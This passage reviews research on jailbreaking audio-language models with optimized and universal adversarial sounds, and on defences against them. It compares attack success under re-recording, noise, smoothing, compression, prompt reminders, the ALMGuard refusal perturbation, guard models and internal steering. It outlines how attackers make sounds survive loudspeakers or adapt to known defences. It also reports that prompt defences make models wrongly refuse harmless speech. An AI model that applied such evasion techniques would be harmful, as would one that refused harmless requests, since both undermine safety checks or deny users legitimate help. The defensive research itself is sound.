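An optimizer tunes an attack sound to the exact numbers the model will receive. Playing the sound through a loudspeaker, compressing the file or filtering it changes those numbers and might spoil the attack. Researchers have tested such changes on several attacks and have also built defences that alter a model's input or its internal signals. In most of their tests, the attacker finished the sound before the defender changed anything.

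### Re-recording the SALMONN sounds

Gupta and colleagues tested nine of their attacks on SALMONN after treating the audio in four ways. They silenced short stretches of it, applied a band-pass filter (which removes everything outside a chosen range of frequencies), ran a denoising program, or played the audio through a loudspeaker and re-recorded it with an iPhone in a quiet room. All nine attacks are universal across written requests, but only the one-second prefix is also universal across recordings. The table gives attack success rates on the 60 requests about hate:

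| Sound | Untreated | Short gaps | Band-pass filter | Denoising | Re-recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song, no limit | 40.0% | 26.7% | 43.3% | 11.7% | 15.0% |
| Song, waveform budget 0.001 | 26.7% | 13.3% | 30.0% | 20.0% | 13.3% |
| Song, below 40 Hz only | 11.7% | 16.7% | 11.7% | 13.3% | 5.0% |
| Song after its own 0.01-second prefix | 16.7% | 13.3% | 11.7% | 11.7% | 5.0% |
| Boy's question, no limit | 33.3% | 36.7% | 50.0% | 31.7% | 16.7% |
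| Boy's question, waveform budget 0.001 | 56.7% | 31.7% | 51.7% | 28.3% | 13.3% |
| Boy's question, below 40 Hz only | 36.7% | 13.3% | 28.3% | 15.0% | 18.3% |
| Song after the universal prefix | 25.0% | 30.0% | 30.0% | 30.0% | 18.3% |
| Boy's question after the universal prefix | 23.3% | 23.3% | 26.7% | 23.3% | 10.0% |
| Average | 30.0% | 22.8% | 31.5% | 20.6% | 12.8% |

Re-recording was the only treatment that made every attack less successful, lowering the success rate by 17.2 percentage points on average. Gupta and colleagues stress that many of the sounds still work after treatment, but the 12.8 percent success rate after re-recording is close to the 8 percent they measured for unoptimized noise. The 95 percent interval for the noise figure is about 4 to 18 percent, so the re-recorded sounds may do little better than noise.

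The rate for the boy's question with a budget of 0.001 fell the most, from 57 to 13 percent. A change that small peaks at -60 dB, where room noise and the loudspeaker's distortion can easily drown it out. Some of the fall may also be regression to the mean, since this sound had the highest untreated rate of the nine.

The universal prefix was more robust to gaps, filtering and denoising, none of which made it less successful. Its amplitude could reach 0.1, a hundred times the smaller budget, and training on several recordings may also have made it more robust.

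The band-pass results raise another doubt about the frequency test. The boy's question, altered only below 40 Hz, kept 17 of its 22 successes after band-pass filtering. Band-pass filters for speech normally remove such low frequencies, so either this one let them through or the jailbreak didn't depend much on them.

An attacker can also make a sound more likely to work through a loudspeaker by simulating the echoes of many rooms during optimization, as Chen and colleagues did for AudioJailbreak. On Qwen-Audio, 88 percent of the resulting attacks still worked when the researchers played them to a phone two metres away. They also tried sounds that an attacker plays after someone else's question to make the model give a fixed, rude reply. Across eight models, these succeeded 30 to 70 percent of the time at three metres, while none made without the simulated echoes worked through the air. Chen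 and colleagues tested universality separately, so all these figures are probably for sounds built for individual requests.

### Noise and smoothing

Smoothing weakened GRM's universal perturbation for Qwen2-Audio much more than added noise did. Wang and colleagues report that Gaussian noise lowered its success rate from 92.31 to 91.35 percent, a difference of one answer out of 104. Local smoothing, which replaces each value with an average of its neighbours, lowered it to 56.73 percent.

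Wang and colleagues suggest that GRM relies on small, carefully tuned differences within its chosen bands, and that smoothing blurs them. They didn't test this explanation, but it is plausible. If a perturbation adds 0.5 to one value and subtracts 0.5 from the next, averaging the pair removes the perturbation. Speech changes more slowly from one value to the next, so averaging preserves more of it.

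Random noise leaves the pattern in place and adds errors that mostly cancel. Suppose the loss is equally sensitive to each of $n$ values, with gradient size $g$. To a first approximation, the two effects on the loss are

$$\text{tuned perturbation: } \epsilon\, g\, n \qquad\qquad \text{random noise: about } \sigma\, g\, \sqrt{n}$$

where $\epsilon$ is the size of the tuned change to each value and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. GRM's perturbation for Qwen2-Audio has 144,000 values. Noise of the same size would therefore have only about 1/380 of its effect. Real models don't respond this evenly, so the ratio is only a rough guide.

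Smoothing also had little effect on two attacks that use coarse edits instead of gradients, as expected from the explanation. One went from 48 to 47 percent and the other from 49 to 52 percent.

But other universal sounds don't follow the same pattern. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *ALMGuard*, rebuilt the SALMONN study's universal prefix for four models, using 100 spoken AdvBench requests for training and 420 for testing. They then tried three simple filters:

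| Model | No filter | Added noise | Local smoothing | Downsampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 54.3% | 18.1% | 46.7% | 8.6% |
| LLaMA-Omni | 26.9% | 20.7% | 22.6% | 21.2% |
| Lyra-Base | 10.0% | 5.5% | 10.7% | 13.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 26.0% | 17.4% | 1.9% | 1.2% |

On Qwen2-Audio, noise weakened the prefix far more than smoothing did, the reverse of the GRM result. On Qwen2.5-Omni, smoothing weakened it more. Part of the disagreement may arise because the prefix changes the waveform, while GRM's perturbation changes the spectrogram. Even noise that is faint on the waveform can greatly alter a quiet Mel band.

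Downsampling reduced the audio to 14,000 samples a second and then restored the original rate, which removes everything above 7,000 Hz. Its large effect on Qwen2-Audio is consistent with the band-removal tests on that model, but those tests also suggest that an attacker who expects those frequencies to be removed can often work around it.

### Compression, reminders and refusal examples

Chen and colleagues also tested AudioJailbreak with MP3 compression, AAC compression and added white noise. Each lowered the success rate on harmful requests, and noise lowered it most, but more than 20 percent of attacks still succeeded.

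The researchers tested two defences from text chatbots on Qwen2-Audio: a written reminder to answer responsibly, and sample exchanges in which an assistant refuses. The plain version of the attack, which doesn't disguise the spoken request, succeeded 90.0 percent of the time with no defence, 63.7 percent with the reminder and 61.4 percent with the examples. Chen and colleagues also used a stricter measure of success, which gave rates of 83.6, 54.8 and 56.4 percent. These attack sounds, too, were probably built for individual requests.

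The defences did less against the universal prefix on the same model. Jin and colleagues found that a reminder cut the attack's success rate from 54.3 to 41.0 percent, while refusal examples left it at 53.3 percent. Both defences also made ordinary transcription worse. The word error rate rose from 6.85 percent to 33.12 percent with the reminder and 15.83 percent with the examples, apparently because the model began refusing to transcribe harmless speech. *SARSteer*, a 2026 paper on steering a model's internal signals towards refusal, likewise reports that prompt-based defences make audio-language models refuse harmless spoken requests.

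Filters that check only a transcript of the audio can miss these attacks, because the transcript may look harmless. A filter can check the model's answer instead, but in the AudioJailbreak tests, Llama Guard 3 flagged 75.6 percent of the safe answers to the plain attack, along with 99.9 percent of the harmful ones. Many of the false alarms were answers that repeated the harmful request without adding any information.

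### A universal perturbation for refusal

ALMGuard turns the method of a universal jailbreak around. Jin and colleagues optimized one perturbation that makes a model refuse harmful speech, and the defender adds it to everything the model hears. In slightly simplified notation, the objective is

$$\min_{\delta}\;\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\mathcal{L}\big(M(S_i+m\odot\delta),\,y_{\text{refusal}}\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad |\delta_{k,t}|\le 0.5$$

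Here $S_i$ is the spectrogram of a harmful spoken request that an attacker has already turned into a jailbreak, and $m$ is a mask that limits the perturbation $\delta$ to selected Mel bands. The target $y_{\text{refusal}}$ is a fixed sentence in which the model apologizes and says it can't fulfil the request. The spectrogram budget is the same as GRM's.

The training set came from 50 spoken AdvBench requests and three attacks, AdvWave, AdvWave-P and PAIR-Audio. AdvWave here puts its sound after the request. PAIR-Audio uses a language model to reword the request before a synthesizer reads it aloud.

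ALMGuard scores Mel bands with the same kind of ratio that GRM later used, but with the gradient of the refusal loss in the numerator. Jin and colleagues averaged both gradients over the training recordings before ranking the bands, and kept the top 48 of 128 for most models. They used all 128 for Qwen2.5-Omni because smaller selections did little against reworded requests.

Unlike a GRM attacker, a defender who runs the model can add the perturbation after converting the audio to a spectrogram, so the perturbed spectrogram doesn't have to be one that a real sound could produce.

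### Results by attack

The table shows attack success rates without and with ALMGuard:

| Attack | Type | Qwen2-Audio | LLaMA-Omni | Lyra-Base | Qwen2.5-Omni |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvWave | Sound built per request | 86.4% / 3.1% | 78.1% / 2.9% | 23.1% / 10.6% | 26.4% / 1.7% |
| AdvWave-P | Sound built per request | 80.8% / 11.7% | 79.0% / 3.5% | 83.8% / 16.2% | 30.4% / 0.0% |
| SALMONN study's prefix | Universal sound | 54.3% / 0.5% | 26.9% / 0.2% | 10.0% / 6.7% | 26.0% / 0.0% |
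| PAIR-Audio | Reworded request | 45.0% / 34.9% | 40.9% / 12.8% | 10.1% / 6.4% | 60.4% / 51.2% |
| PAP-Audio | Persuasive wording | 47.6% / 46.2% | 35.2% / 26.9% | 4.1% / 0.7% | 77.9% / 70.3% |
| In-context attack | Examples of compliance | 1.2% / 0.4% | 29.0% / 2.1% | 42.7% / 40.2% | 0.2% / 1.0% |

ALMGuard almost eliminated the universal prefix's success on three of the four models, although it was not trained on that attack. Across the four, the prefix's average success rate fell from 29.3 to 1.9 percent. The defence was much less effective against persuasive wording, where the average fell only from 41.2 to 36.0 percent. The paper's headline figure of 4.6 percent is the average for AdvWave alone. Across all six attacks, the average fell from 41.6 to 14.6 percent.

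The AdvWave percentages are consistent with a test on all 520 AdvBench requests, including the 50 used in training. This overlap hardly matters, because even if all 16 successes on Qwen2-Audio came from the other 470 requests, the rate would be only 3.4 percent. AdvBench's near-duplicates are a bigger concern, as they were for GRM.

Jin and colleagues believe that ALMGuard activates "safety shortcuts", patterns in the input that a well-trained model already associates with refusal. But ALMGuard might also work by disrupting fragile attack sounds, as ordinary noise can. On Qwen2-Audio, plain noise cut AdvWave's success rate to 3.7 percent, nearly as low as the 3.1 percent with ALMGuard.

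The results on LLaMA-Omni are better evidence that the optimized pattern itself promotes refusal. There, AdvWave's success rate was 54.8 percent with noise and 2.9 percent with ALMGuard. PAIR-Audio contains no finely tuned sound to disrupt, yet ALMGuard cut its success rate from 40.9 to 12.8 percent, while noise cut it only to 36.2 percent. Random noise in the same Mel bands and with the same budget would have been a closer control.

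### The cost to harmless requests

On Qwen2-Audio, ALMGuard raised the word error rate from 6.85 to 8.70 percent and lowered the quality of replies to ordinary audio questions from 6.25 to 5.69 on a 10-point scale. Jin and colleagues call these losses negligible, but the drop in quality seems larger than that. On Lyra-Base, both measures improved slightly. LLaMA-Omni's quality score fell from 4.95 to 4.68.

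Qwen2.5-Omni's quality score fell the most under ALMGuard, from 7.26 to 6.02. On that model, refusal examples were nearly as effective at stopping attacks (on average, 21.5 percent succeeded, compared with 20.7 percent under ALMGuard), and they raised the quality score to 7.71. An operator of Qwen2.5-Omni would have little reason to prefer ALMGuard unless they were mainly worried about optimized sounds.

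Neither measure directly counts how often the model refuses harmless requests. Such a count would be a useful test for a perturbation trained to produce an apology, particularly with innocent questions that sound dangerous.

Choosing which bands to perturb mainly protects transcription. When Jin and colleagues perturbed all 128 bands on Qwen2-Audio, AdvWave's success rate stayed at 3.1 percent, but the word error rate rose to 26.85 percent. GRM's full-band attack damaged transcription to a similar degree. Adding a transcription term to ALMGuard's objective barely helped, leaving the error rate at 24.73 percent. With 16 bands, the error rate was 7.61 percent, and AdvWave-P succeeded 12.5 percent of the time, close to its rate with 48 bands. Sixteen bands may be enough against this kind of attack, though reworded requests are harder to stop with fewer bands.

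### A guarantee that depends on the attacker

Jin and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument that ALMGuard should work on new attacks. If $\hat R$ is the average refusal loss on $n$ training examples, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $R$ is the average loss in real use, then with probability at least $1-\alpha$,

$$R \le \hat R+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{2n}}$$

The 50 requests and three attacks give 150 examples. At 95 percent confidence, the square-root term is about 0.11, so the loss in real use should exceed the training loss by at most about 0.11.

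This formula holds for a perturbation chosen without looking at the examples, but the researchers optimized theirs on the same examples. They would need new examples or a bound that accounts for the optimization. The formula also assumes that the training examples are independent random draws from the attacks the model will face in use. Three attacks on each of 50 requests aren't independent, and an attacker who learns about the defence can create attacks unlike any in the training set.

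### Attackers who know the defence

Jin and colleagues reran AdvWave on LLaMA-Omni with each defence switched on throughout the optimization, so that the attack could adapt to it. More than 70 percent of attacks then succeeded against every simple filter and prompt defence, including the refusal examples, which had previously held AdvWave to 21.7 percent. Smoothing made the optimized attacks more successful, perhaps because optimizing on smoothed audio made them more robust.

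ALMGuard did best, but it lost most of its protection. Jin and colleagues report that it reduced AdvWave's success rate by 11.9 percent from the original 78.1 percent. That leaves a success rate of about 66 percent if they mean percentage points, or about 69 percent if they mean a proportion. For attacks finished before the defence was applied, the rate was 2.9 percent. They describe ALMGuard's result as strong robustness, which is true only in comparison with the other defences.

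The large rise isn't surprising, because ALMGuard adds the same perturbation every time. An attacker who has a copy of the perturbation can treat the defended model as a slightly different model with its own gradients. Keeping the perturbation secret would help, but perhaps not for long. Jin and colleagues published their code, and the highest-ranked bands overlap considerably across their four models, so an attacker might be able to compute a close substitute.

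This adaptive test used a separate sound for each request. A universal sound has to work on many requests at once, so overcoming ALMGuard with one may be harder. The universal prefix's 0.5 percent success rate on Qwen2-Audio still applies only to an attacker who didn't take the defence into account, as do the figures for noise and smoothing against GRM.

### Guard models and defences inside the model

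A separate model can also check the audio before the main model answers. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Omni for this job in *Speech-Audio Compositional Attacks on Multimodal LLMs and Their Defense with SALMONN-Guard*, using about 10,000 examples, 8,545 of them harmful. The resulting model, SALMONN-Guard, checks speech, other sounds and the written prompt together.

SALMONN-Guard was tested on 2,481 attacks that anyone could assemble from ordinary recordings. Some overlap harmful speech with harmless speech, some put violent or sexual sounds behind a harmless speaker, and others hide a request in a conversation between two people. These attacks succeeded 66.75 percent of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 11.32 percent against SALMONN-Guard, although the abstract gives the guard's rate as 20 percent. The guard raised no false alarms on 400 harmless recordings. It let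 through 0 and 3 percent of two other kinds of attack, which insert or edit speech and were absent from its training.

For the overlapping speech and background sounds, the test question was whether the audio was suitable for some purpose, such as playing to a young child. A wrong answer counted as a successful attack, so much of the benchmark measures whether a model recognizes harmful audio. The attacks used no gradients, so the results don't establish how the guard would handle a universal perturbation. Since SALMONN-Guard is built on an open audio-language model, an attacker with its weights could try to optimize one sound against both the guard and the model it protects.

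Other defences work inside the model. In *AEGIS*, Liao, Chiu and colleagues (2026) found that signs of a harmful request often remain detectable in a model's middle layers even when the model complies. When AEGIS detects these signs, it switches on small added components in later layers that steer the model towards refusal. Across six models and three sets of jailbreaks, it cut the average rate of unsafe answers from 17.9 to 0.4 percent, with only a slight increase in refusals of harmless requests. That average covers only fixed collections of attacks. Because the detector relies on gradual internal signals, an attacker with the weights could add a term to the objective that rewards sounds that don't trigger it.
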